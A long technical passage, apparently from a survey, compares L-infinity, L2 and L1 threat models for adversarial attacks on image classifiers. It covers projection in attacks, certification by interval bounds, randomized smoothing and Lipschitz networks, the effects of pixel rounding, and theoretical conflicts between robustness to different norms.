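The same paper explains why image size matters. Practitioners usually give a neuron with $d$ inputs initial weights with a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. The absolute weights of a neuron connected to every colour value then add up to roughly $d\times 1/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to $d$, but they didn't allow for the shrinking weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that it grows in proportion to $\sqrt d$ for a wide class of networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. The proof assumes independent random weights, so it holds strictly only before training, and it doesn't cover networks with residual connections.

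The effect of image size on an attack depends on whether we fix the radius or the typical change per pixel. As images get larger at a fixed radius, the damage grows like $\sqrt d$ for the cube, stays level for the L2 ball, and shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ for the cross-polytope. If the L2 and L1 budgets grow with the image so that the typical change per pixel stays the same, the damage grows like $\sqrt d$ under all three norms.

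To see whether the effect persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to up to 256 by copying pixels. The L1 norm of the trained networks' gradients still grew like $\sqrt d$, although the copies added no information and accuracy on clean images didn't change. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and eventually removed it. The vulnerability therefore seems to come more from the networks than from the size of the images, at least for attacks as small as these, which changed each pixel value by about a fifth of a grey level.

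Their networks resembled the evenly weighted model much more than the concentrated one. Across training methods, the L1 norm of the gradient was almost exactly proportional to its L2 norm, as expected if its entries were unrelated and of similar size. If the entries followed a bell curve, the L1 norm would be about 44 times the L2 norm for CIFAR-10. To first order, an attack on such a network within the cube of radius 8/255 would then raise the loss nearly three times as much as one within the L2 ball of radius 0.5.

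### Searching the three shapes

When a step of PGD leaves the perturbation set, the attack moves back to the nearest point inside it. The method for computing this projection depends on the set's shape.

For the cube, the attacker reduces any entry of the change larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value to $\varepsilon$, keeping its sign. For the L2 ball, if the length of the whole change exceeds $\varepsilon$, the attacker shrinks every entry by the same factor until the length equals $\varepsilon$. The cross-polytope takes more work. If the absolute values of the entries sum to more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker sorts the entries by absolute value, finds the amount $\tau$ for which $\sum_i\max(\lvert\delta_i\rvert-\tau,0)=\varepsilon$, and moves every entry towards zero by $\tau$, stopping at zero. The table shows the result of each procedure for the change (0.06, −0.04, 0.01) with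 $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Set | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | cut off at 0.05 | (0.05, −0.04, 0.01) |
| L2 ball | length 0.073, so multiply by 0.687 | (0.041, −0.027, 0.007) |
| Cross-polytope | $\tau=0.025$ | (0.035, −0.015, 0) |

Sorting 3,072 numbers takes very little time compared with computing a network's gradient, so speed is a poor reason to prefer the cube for attacks. The cube does make it easier to keep the attacked image's values between 0 and 1, as they must be. That limit applies to each value separately, as the cube's does, so one clipping step enforces both exactly. For the other two shapes, projecting and then clipping gives a valid image inside the set, but not always the nearest one, so an attack that does this can be weaker than it should be.

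### Proofs with intervals

The cube's advantage is larger for proofs. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given radius alters the prediction, and interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to get one. The cube gives each input value $x_i$ its own interval, from $x_i-\varepsilon$ to $x_i+\varepsilon$, and the method carries these intervals through the network one layer at a time.

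If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have

$$m'=Wm+b,\qquad r'=\lvert W\rvert\,r,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and offsets, and $\lvert W\rvert$ replaces every weight by its absolute value. At the first layer, $r'$ is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of each neuron's weights. This is the dual-norm formula again, and it is exact for each neuron. The common activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so one applies it to both ends of each interval. At the output, one checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct class, minus that of each rival, is still positive.

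The bounds become loose because the method ignores how neurons depend on each other, and the errors compound over many layers. Suppose two inputs each range from −1 to 1, and one neuron computes their sum while another computes their difference. Both neurons range from −2 to 2. If the next layer adds the two neurons, the method gives a range from −4 to 4, but the true result is twice the first input, so it stays between −2 and 2.

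Training can compensate by favouring weights that keep the intervals narrow. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical run on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP, a method that combines intervals with tighter linear bounds. Training lasts 200 epochs, and the radius rises from zero to 8/255 over the first 100. An image counts as certified at a given radius only if the lower bound on its score lead over every other class is positive.

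For an L2 ball or a cross-polytope, the dual norm gives exact intervals for the first layer, but these intervals don't capture how the perturbation budget limits the neurons jointly. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that a leading competition for verification tools tested only L-infinity changes. They add that, at the competition's scale, no tool that works on an already trained model had recorded nontrivial results for L2 changes on adversarially trained networks.

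### Proofs with random noise

Randomized smoothing needs no access to a network's layers, and it suits the L2 ball. One adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the class that wins the vote. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the vote cannot change within an L2 radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $p$ is a cautious estimate of the winner's share of the vote and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The guarantee works for any classifier underneath. Moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies, and if the old and new clouds overlap heavily, the vote can't shift much. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the overlap depends only on the Euclidean distance moved.

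The *Canaries* experiments use $\sigma=0.25$, with 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 more to estimate its share. A share of at least 90% gives a radius of 0.32. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the statistical margin for error limits the radius to 0.80.

An L2 certificate also covers any cube that fits inside the ball. The cube's corners lie $\sqrt d$ times its radius from the centre, so an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 covers a cube of radius

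$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3072}}=0.0090,$$

or about 2.3 grey levels, well short of the standard eight. For an ImageNet photograph at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the same L2 radius of 0.5 covers a third of a grey level, which is less than an 8-bit file can store.

### Is there a better noise for the cube?

Three papers from 2020 argue, each under different assumptions, that no other noise would improve on dividing by $\sqrt d$, even though this method certifies a whole ball to cover a cube that fills almost none of it.

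Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider every noise distribution but require the guarantee to hold for every underlying classifier, so the noise must hide every shift in the cube. At least $d/2$ of these shifts are perpendicular to each other and have length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, the distance from the cube's center to a corner. Hiding them all takes noise whose variance per pixel grows in proportion to $d$. They infer that certifying an ℓ2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by $\sqrt d$ is almost the best possible method.

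Their theorem describes how the required noise grows with image size, but its constants are too small to rule out much at CIFAR-10's size. If the winning class leads the vote by 50 percentage points, the bound for a cube of 8/255 requires noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.09 per value, less than the 0.25 that people already use. Gaussian smoothing would need about 2.6 with the same lead, which would hide the image.

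*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves a tighter limit. It assumes that the noise is independent and identically distributed across values, and that the certificate uses only the probabilities of the two leading classes. The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all the values. Shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ moves the sum by $d\varepsilon$, while the noise spreads it by only $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the shift outgrows the spread as $d$ increases. With $\sigma=0.25$ and class probabilities of 90% and 10%, no such noise can certify a cube larger than 2.6 grey levels on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise achieves 1.5, so other noise could enlarge the certified cube by at most a factor of 1.7.

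Noise drawn uniformly from a cube is much worse against attacks in a cube, even though it seems the natural match. Kumar and colleagues show that with the same variance it can certify less than a tenth of a grey level. A cube of noise shifted by 8/255 along a single axis still overlaps 96% of its old position, but the overlap falls to about $10^{-49}$ when the cube is shifted by that amount along every axis.

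For the same reason, cube-shaped noise works very well against L1 attacks, which can't move many values far. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives the best noise shape for each norm when the vote is close. The best shape is a cube for L1 and a ball for L2. For L-infinity it is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from, but a ball approximates it well.

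Yang and colleagues also prove the broadest of the three barriers. They allow the noise to differ from image to image and require only that smoothing leave well-separated images distinguishable. As the image dimension $d$ grows, any such method that uses only class probabilities under noise is limited to an L-infinity radius of order $1/\sqrt d$. The proof treats two classes, but it carries over to current multi-class methods because they compare the top two. It does not cover methods that gather more information about the classifier. One such method existed in 2020, and it ran about 100 times slower.

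All of these barriers concern smoothing. They don't rule out other proofs for the cube, and the best certified results at 8/255 use one.

### What current certificates cover

The other approach limits how fast a network's scores can change. If the lead of the top class can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a lead of $m$ certifies a radius of $m/L$. $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such networks, points out that a network with a known constant can certify an image in a single run. The constant is at most the largest dual norm of the lead's gradient over all inputs. The dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm, so an L-infinity certificate requires a bound on the gradient's L1 norm, which can be up to $\sqrt d$ times its L2 norm.

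That penalty shows up in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), where detectors flag any image whose score lead is suspiciously small. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the L-infinity version of one detector wrongly flagged 80% of clean images at 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255. The paper describes this as much worse than its L2 results and attributes it to the geometry of the norms. However, the corners of those two cubes lie at L2 distances of 0.33 and 0.43, and the L2 version wrongly flagged 75.8% of clean images at a radius of 0.3 and 93.6% at 0.5. The L-infinity version thus did about as well as the L2 version on balls large enough to contain the cubes.

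Researchers report certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of images for which a verifier proves robustness within the radius. It can't exceed the accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. The radii that researchers can certify differ greatly between norms:

- **L-infinity.** The usual CIFAR-10 radii are 2/255 and 8/255, the second being the same as in attack tests. At 8/255, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods are the undisputed leaders.
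- **L2.** *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10 at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, ahead of the earlier methods in its comparison at all three. On ImageNet, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters and gained up to 8% in certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz models at a radius of 1. That radius covers a cube of two thirds of a grey level.
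- **L1.** *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports about 84 to 85% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 and 76 to 77% at 3, running on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. In 2020 the best figures from Yang and colleagues were 74% and 40%. Even a radius of 3 is a quarter of the budget of 12 common in attack tests.

The L1 results also fit the theory about image size. At a radius of 4, Yang and colleagues certified 39% of ImageNet images and at most 33% of CIFAR-10 images, although ImageNet inputs have about fifty times as many values.

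### Are norm-ball certificates worth having?

A certificate holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues, who defend research on certification, see this as its main attraction because it ends the cycle in which each new attack breaks the last defence. They prove that a model's accuracy against any attacker confined to the ball is at least the expected share of images that the model both classifies correctly and can certify.

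The proof assumes that images from different classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart and that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. The second assumption is doubtful at the standard budget of 8/255. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right that about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images attacked at this budget no longer show their original class, a model certified around the original version of such an image will still give the attacked version the original label, which people would call wrong.

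Mangal and colleagues also address the complaint that norm balls are both too weak a threat model, because real attackers needn't stay inside one, and too strong, because an attacker must control every input value to use the whole ball. They reply that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is a minimum requirement, and that the same tools extend to other changes. For example, one can bound the angle of a rotation. They doubt that anyone could certify robustness to all changes that preserve an image's meaning, because this would require a formal definition of similarity. Using a second network to judge similarity wouldn't help, since an attacker could fool both.

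This is a good argument against relying on learned measures of similarity. It is weaker when the attacker's options are easy to describe without a norm, for example if the attacker can cover one small patch of an image. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that certifies detection of patch attacks.

The more practical objection is that certification takes a lot of computation or makes the model less accurate. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations have adopted certified defences. They report that leading tools for verifying a finished model could take five minutes per image and still settled at most 80% of cases on a small network. Smoothing is faster but needs hundreds or thousands of runs of the model per image. Zhang and colleagues measured 3.8 seconds per ImageNet image on a V100, an older data-centre GPU. Lipschitz networks are quick to certify, but they restrict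 the model's design and lose accuracy on clean images. Mangal and colleagues argue that this loss is not inevitable, because a function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify always exists if the classes are far enough apart. They also argue that training with certification built in is the best way to look for such a function, but its existence does not show that training will find it.

Zhang and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, under which the system rejects every successful attack within the radius but may also reject clean images. On a CIFAR-10 network with a known Lipschitz constant, the fully certified version rejected 58.5% of clean images at an L2 radius of 0.5. At that rate, a content filter that sends rejected uploads to human reviewers would send them more than half of its clean uploads.

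## Pixel limits, rounding and resolution in stored images

So far we have assumed that each colour value can be any real number. In a stored image, each value has a minimum and a maximum and can take only 256 levels, and the number of values depends on the size of the image. These properties change all three perturbation sets, but they affect the cube least.

### Where black and white cut the sets

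Under a budget of 8 grey levels, a value of 100 can move anywhere from 92 to 108, but a value of 250 can only move between 242 and 255. The valid part of the cube is still a box, but some sides are shorter. A black value can only get lighter, so it loses half its range, and the sign attack has no effect there if the gradient points towards darker. An attacker can still move every value by the full 8 levels by moving each one away from the nearer end of the scale.

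Pixel limits remove much more of the cross-polytope. At the usual L1 budget of 12, all its corners lie outside the set of legal images, because no value can move by more than 1. To use the whole budget, an attacker must change at least 12 values, or at least 24 if the image is a uniform mid-grey.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, worked out how pixel limits change the best L1 attack on a linear model. The attacker ranks the values by absolute weight, pushes the first to black or white, then the second, and continues until the budget runs out. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this changes about 25 values on average. The dual-norm formula puts the whole budget on the value with the largest weight, so it overstates what an L1 attacker can do to a real image.

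The limits also affect the search. Earlier versions of PGD for L1 projected each step onto the cross-polytope and then clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping wastes budget that the attacker could have used on other values. For example, an image might have two values, 0.9 and 0.5, with an L1 budget of 0.5 and a step that would raise them by 0.6 and 0.5. Projection reduces both changes by 0.3, to 0.3 and 0.2. The first value can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.2, and two fifths of the budget is unused.

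The exact projection takes the room into account from the start. Write $\delta_i$ for the proposed change to value $i$ and $\gamma_i$ for the distance it can travel in that direction before it reaches black or white. If the proposed changes exceed the budget even after each is capped at $\gamma_i$, the attacker looks for the reduction $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ \min(\lvert\delta_i\rvert-\lambda,\ \gamma_i)\bigr)=\varepsilon .$$

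In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the changes are 0.1 and 0.4, which use the budget exactly. Croce and Hein show that the exact method takes essentially no longer to compute than the ordinary L1 projection. They also prove that project-then-clip never lands farther from the original image, in L1 distance, than the exact method. In simulations of steps that changed fewer than 50 values, project-then-clip landed deep inside the set. SLIDE, an existing attack, changed 31 values per step, so it had difficulty reaching much of the set.

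Using the exact projection strengthened almost every attack Croce and Hein tried, though it helped the older attacks only slightly. Their own attack gained more, but it also adapts the number of values it changes and begins its search in a cross-polytope three times the allowed size. An L1 version of AutoAttack, which combines their attack with others, lowered the published L1 scores of several CIFAR-10 models. Two models trained against all three norms fell from reported robust accuracies of 54.0% and 53.0% to 46.8% and 46.5%, and a third model fell from 59.6% to 7.6%. These drops are due more to the weakness of the original tests than to the projection. When Croce and Hein ran five older attacks with more computation and kept the worst result for each image, the resulting accuracies were within a percentage point of the same figures.

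A poor search for perturbations can also make adversarial training fail. A network that Croce and Hein trained against SLIDE learned to resist SLIDE, but its accuracy under their stronger attack fell to nearly zero. Training with the stronger attack gave 60.3% accuracy at a budget of 12. They suspect that training with SLIDE failed because its perturbations were too similar in sparsity.

### Saving an attack to a file

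In an 8-bit file, the cube of radius 8/255 is a grid. Each value can stay the same or move up or down by as many as eight levels, which gives 17 options. For an image with 3072 values, the grid therefore holds at most $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$, far too many to search exhaustively. The smallest possible change to a value is one level, which also restricts the perturbations available under L1 and L2 budgets.

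An L1 budget of 12 allows a total change of 3,060 grey levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attacker cannot change all of them by even one level. The L2 budget of 0.5 is large enough to change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one level, but in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it allows a one-level change to at most 16,256 of them, or 11%. An L2 attack that changes more values than that must change some by less than one level, and an 8-bit image cannot store those smaller changes.

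Rounding to the nearest level can also push a change out of the other two sets, but never out of the cube if its budget is a whole number of levels. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.6 of a level has an L1 size of 7.2, but rounding makes each change a full level and raises the L1 size to 12.05. If the cube's budget isn't a whole number of levels, rounding down reduces the usable budget. For example, 0.031 is 7.9 levels, so each value in a stored image can change by at most seven.

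Most attacks do not restrict their search to the whole pixel levels that stored images use. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) examined 35 published methods for finding adversarial examples and found that 34 of them worked in real numbers. It also tested 20 public tools at their default settings. For 14 of them, some of the adversarial images no longer fooled the classifier after conversion to whole levels. The table gives six of the results on ImageNet, each from 100 photographs.

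| Attack | Success in real numbers | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | 100% | 53% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 100% | 10% |

The tools attacked different networks, so the rows aren't a fair ranking, but the way each attack works explains the pattern. The basic iterative method repeats the sign attack in steps of whole grey levels, which leaves nothing to round. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past the point where the prediction flips, and a small rounding error can undo that. Bu and colleagues produced the same failure in the basic iterative method by running a version from another toolkit, which finishes by moving the attacked image back towards the original until it only just fools the network.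 Rounding removed 90% of that version's successes. NES-PGD also searches a cube, but its step sizes vary and can leave values that need rounding, so searching a cube doesn't by itself prevent these failures.

Carlini and Wagner had already observed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that rounding rarely matters for a sign attack that moves pixels by 10% of their range, but that they could not ignore it for their own much smaller changes. They counted an attack only if it still worked after rounding, and when rounding weakened an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Bu and colleagues confirmed on MNIST that this repair recovers many of the lost attacks without making the changes larger. *DMS* (2024) describes another remedy, which uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

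Rounding affects benchmark scores more under some norms than others. Someone testing against the cube can change pixels by whole levels and lose almost nothing. Under L2, the error is serious for large photographs, because rounding 150,528 values that fall at random between levels adds a change with an L2 length of about 0.44, nearly all of a 0.5 budget.

A certificate for every point of the real-valued cube also covers the grid of storable images inside it. But a verifier may report a counterexample that no image file can store. Using the demonstration settings of the tool MIPVerify, Bu and colleagues obtained counterexamples for 42 of 100 MNIST digits, and none was still a counterexample after rounding.

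### Rounding as a defence on MNIST

A defender can also round, and much more coarsely. On MNIST, rounding every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 before classification nearly cancels the standard attack, which can change each pixel by up to 0.3. The attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, which rounds back to 0, or lower a white one only to 0.7, which rounds back to 1. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1. Only the 6% between 0.2 and 0.8, about 47 of 784 pixels, can cross the threshold. These are probably mostly the grey edges of pen strokes, where a flip makes the stroke slightly thicker or thinner.

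The same paper reports that an ordinary network with this rounding step and no adversarial training had an error rate of at most 11.4% under an iterated sign attack at 0.3, about as good as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used stronger attacks in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, they added attacks that estimate the gradient numerically or use only the model's predictions, and kept the best attack for each image.

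| Model | Accuracy at 0.3 | Median size of the smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0.08 |
| The same kind of network, with rounding | 64% | 0.34 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 88% | 0.34 |
| Schott and colleagues' model, with rounding | 77% | 0.44 |

Adversarial training is clearly better than rounding alone at a budget of exactly 0.3, but the median image needs the same change to fool either model. The budget also affects how the adversarially trained network compares with Schott and colleagues' model, which learns what each digit looks like and picks the one that best explains the image. The adversarially trained network does better at 0.3, but Schott and colleagues note that the order would reverse at 0.35. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network at 0.3, and their plots show its accuracy dropping sharply just above that budget.

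*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) cites evidence that networks adversarially trained on MNIST learn filters that threshold the pixels. In its experiments, adding a thresholding layer by hand, with no other change to the network or its training, gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

A high score at 0.3 on MNIST is thus weak evidence that a model has learned the shapes of digits. In the *Ensemble Adversarial Training* experiments, rotating the digits by 20 degrees before the attack cut the accuracy of both the rounding network and Mądry and colleagues' network to 65%, although both still classified over 95% of the rotated digits correctly without an attack. Flipping five random pixels as well cut both accuracies to below 50%. Rounding can also hide meaningful changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded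 Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows digits altered enough that a person labels them differently, but rounding makes them identical to the originals, so the model still assigns the original label with high confidence.

If the images are truly black and white, the cube is not useful. Flipping one pixel is a change of size 1, so any L-infinity budget below 1 permits no change and a budget of 1 permits every possible image. The L1 norm is a sensible measure because it counts the flips. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), flipping at most 7 of 784 pixels fooled a network on 80% of the MNIST digits tested. Those seven pixels, chosen by the attacker, did far more harm than the 47 or so that the cube makes available.

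Photographs use the whole range of values, so coarse rounding does more damage to them. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports tests on vision foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. Rounding every value to three levels gave an accuracy of 85.85% on clean images and 80.08% under PGD. Dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, raised these figures to 91.74% and 87.81%, still with three levels, so plain rounding had evidently destroyed detail that the models needed.

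### The same budget at another resolution

An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four grey levels at any image resolution. The other two budgets limit the total change across the image, so the average change they allow per value depends on how many values the image has.

| | 32 × 32 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2 length of a corner of the 4/255 cube | 0.87 | 6.1 |
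| L1 size of the same corner | 48 | 2,361 |
| L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly | 2.3 grey levels | 0.33 grey levels |
| L1 budget of 12, spread evenly | 1.0 grey level | 0.02 grey levels |
| Share of values an L1 budget of 12 can turn from black to white | 0.39% | 0.008% |

Enlarging an attacked image from 32 to 224 pixels on a side, by copying each pixel into a 7-by-7 block, leaves the picture and the perturbation looking the same apart from their size. The perturbation's L-infinity norm doesn't change, but its L2 norm grows by a factor of 7 and its L1 norm by a factor of 49. Allowing the same pattern at the larger size would therefore mean raising the L2 budget from 0.5 to 3.5 and the L1 budget from 12 to 588.

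L2 figures are easy to misread for this reason. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) found that the average L2 size of successful attacks on ImageNet could differ by 1.01 depending on which 1,000 photographs a researcher sampled. That is twice the CIFAR-10 budget, but spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values it is only two thirds of a grey level per value. The average L-infinity size could differ by 0.03, or nearly eight grey levels, which is a large difference at any resolution.

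An L-infinity budget allows the same maximum change to each pixel value at any resolution, but the test still tends to get harder on larger images because the attacker can change more values, as the results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest.

### Norms between L1 and L2

One way around this problem is to set the budget separately for each dataset, according to how much it reduces accuracy. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, did this in a study of the shapes between the cross-polytope ($p = 1$) and the ball ($p = 2$). They attacked five convolutional networks and four transformers on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a collection of flower photographs and one of German traffic signs. For each network, dataset and value of $p$, they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its clean level.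 This made the attacks equally damaging, and they then compared what the perturbations looked like. Both attack algorithms they used keep pixel values within the allowed range.

Duhme and colleagues scored each perturbation for sparsity, meaning that a few values carry most of the change, and for smoothness, meaning that neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. They used two established measures of sparsity and three new measures of smoothness, one of which is how much a perturbation changes when blurred. The best $p$ was the one whose lowest score across the five measures was highest. It usually fell between 1.3 and 1.5, near 1.3 for the convolutional networks and somewhat higher, with more scatter, for the transformers. They conclude that the usual choices of 1 and 2 are generally suboptimal.

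Part of that conclusion follows from the scoring. Duhme and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 over the range of $p$ for each network and dataset. Smoothness broadly rises with $p$ and sparsity broadly falls, so at either end some measure is likely to be close to its minimum, and choosing the $p$ whose lowest score is highest will give a value in between. The location of the optimum is more informative, but it depends partly on the attack algorithms. Sparsity peaked near 1.3 rather than at the expected 1, which Duhme and colleagues attribute mainly to using a different attack at exactly $p = 1$ than at other values.

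They are interested in sparse and smooth changes because these are supposed to be harder to see, but they didn't show the images to any observers. They also didn't test any norm above $p = 2$, so their range of 1.3 to 1.5 comes from comparing the cross-polytope, the ball and the shapes between them, without the cube.

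## Experiments on whether robustness to one shape carries over to another

Testers could rely on the cube alone if every model robust to it were also robust to the L2 ball and the cross-polytope. Geometry guarantees this only for very small L2 changes, because the largest L2 ball inside a cube of radius 8/255 has a radius one sixteenth of the usual L2 budget. Theoretical results suggest conflicting answers about whether protection extends further.

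### Proofs that norms can conflict

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proves that the best boundary between two classes can depend on the norm. In the paper's example, one class lies on a sphere and the other on a larger sphere with the same centre. The best boundary for a norm runs midway between the classes, measured in that norm, so for L2 it is a third sphere halfway between the two.

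To find a point on the L-infinity boundary, one can rest a cube on the north pole of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then equally far from both classes in L-infinity distance. If the spheres have radii $r_1$ and $r_2$, the centre's height $\Delta$ above the pole satisfies

$$(d+3)\,\Delta^2+4r_1\Delta=r_2^2-r_1^2 .$$

In many dimensions, the cube's corners reach the outer sphere while the cube is still small. If the spheres have radii of 1 and 3, the L2 boundary is 1 above the pole in any number of dimensions. The L-infinity boundary is 0.93 above the pole in two dimensions but only 0.05 above it in 3,072, and its height shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. If a classifier learned the L-infinity boundary, an L2 attacker starting at the pole would need at most a twentieth of the change needed to cross the L2 boundary.

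The conflict in this example runs in only one direction, because someone who wants the same L-infinity budget for every point could use the L2 boundary, which is the halfway sphere, without losing any robustness. Where all coordinates are equal, the two original spheres are $2/\sqrt d$, or 0.036, apart in L-infinity distance, so no boundary can protect every point against L-infinity changes larger than 0.018. The halfway sphere protects every point up to that limit, because an L-infinity change of size $t$ has an L2 length of at most $t\sqrt d$.

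Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offered their theorem to explain MNIST results that Schott and colleagues had published earlier that year. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against the cube fell to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks and to 0% under attacks that limit only how many pixels change. Schott and colleagues called this overfitting to L-infinity. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the network had learned exactly what it was trained to do, and that Schott and colleagues' own models had similar gaps. One scored 80% under L2 attacks and 8% under L-infinity attacks, while the version with rounding scored 39% and 77%.

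*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved that the conflict can be stronger, with robustness to one perturbation set ruling out robustness to another. Each example in their setting has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p_0 \ge 1/2$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ for a constant $\alpha$. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but with 3,072 of them and $\alpha=2$, the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

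An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta$, which is 0.072 here, can shift every weak feature so that its mean matches that of the opposite class. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy averaged over these two attacks.

To see why, suppose the L-infinity attacker alters examples labelled +1 and the L1 attacker alters examples labelled −1. In both altered groups, the strong feature is +1 with probability $p_0$ and the weak features have mean $-\eta$. The groups are statistically identical but have opposite labels, so a classifier can gain accuracy on one only by losing accuracy on the other.

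A model can easily resist either attack alone, but resisting both is difficult. A model that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by the L-infinity attack, and one that sums the weak features would withstand L1 changes of up to about 111 on a typical example. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such data are much simpler than real images, so the theorem shows that a total conflict between the two kinds of robustness is possible, but not that one occurs with photographs.

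### Why two norms may cover the third

A more hopeful result comes from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, who calculated how much L2 robustness follows from withstanding both the cube and the cross-polytope. If nothing else is known about the model, the guarantee ends at the shortest change that lies outside both sets. With budgets of 8/255 and 12 on CIFAR-10, that change moves one value by just over 8 grey levels and each of the others by about one. Its L2 length is

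$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}\approx 0.22,$$

less than half the usual L2 budget.

The guarantee is much larger for an affine classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the inputs plus constants. Its boundary between two classes is flat. If the cube and the cross-polytope both lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, so does every mixture of a point from one and a point from the other. These mixtures fill the convex hull of the two sets. The largest L2 ball that fits inside the hull has a radius of

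$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-\varphi+\varphi^2}},$$

where $\varphi$ is the fractional part of $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty$. For the usual budgets, the ratio is 382.5 and $\varphi$ is 0.5, so the radius is $12/\sqrt{382.25}=0.614$. (The authors' later paper on fine-tuning prints 0.6178.) This is comfortably more than 0.5.

The worst case for this guarantee is a classifier that relies almost equally on about 382 of the 3,072 values and ignores the rest. An L2 attacker fools it by changing each of those values by 8 grey levels. A larger image doesn't help the attacker, because the hull's radius doesn't depend on the number of values in the image. The radius guaranteed by the union alone does shrink as images get larger.

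Many deep networks divide the space of images into regions and apply a different affine rule in each, so the hull result is exact only if the cube and the cross-polytope around an image both fit within one region. Croce and Hein therefore added a training penalty that pushes region borders away from the training images in both L1 and L-infinity distance. On four datasets, this produced the first networks with useful proofs of robustness under all three norms, although the networks and budgets were small.

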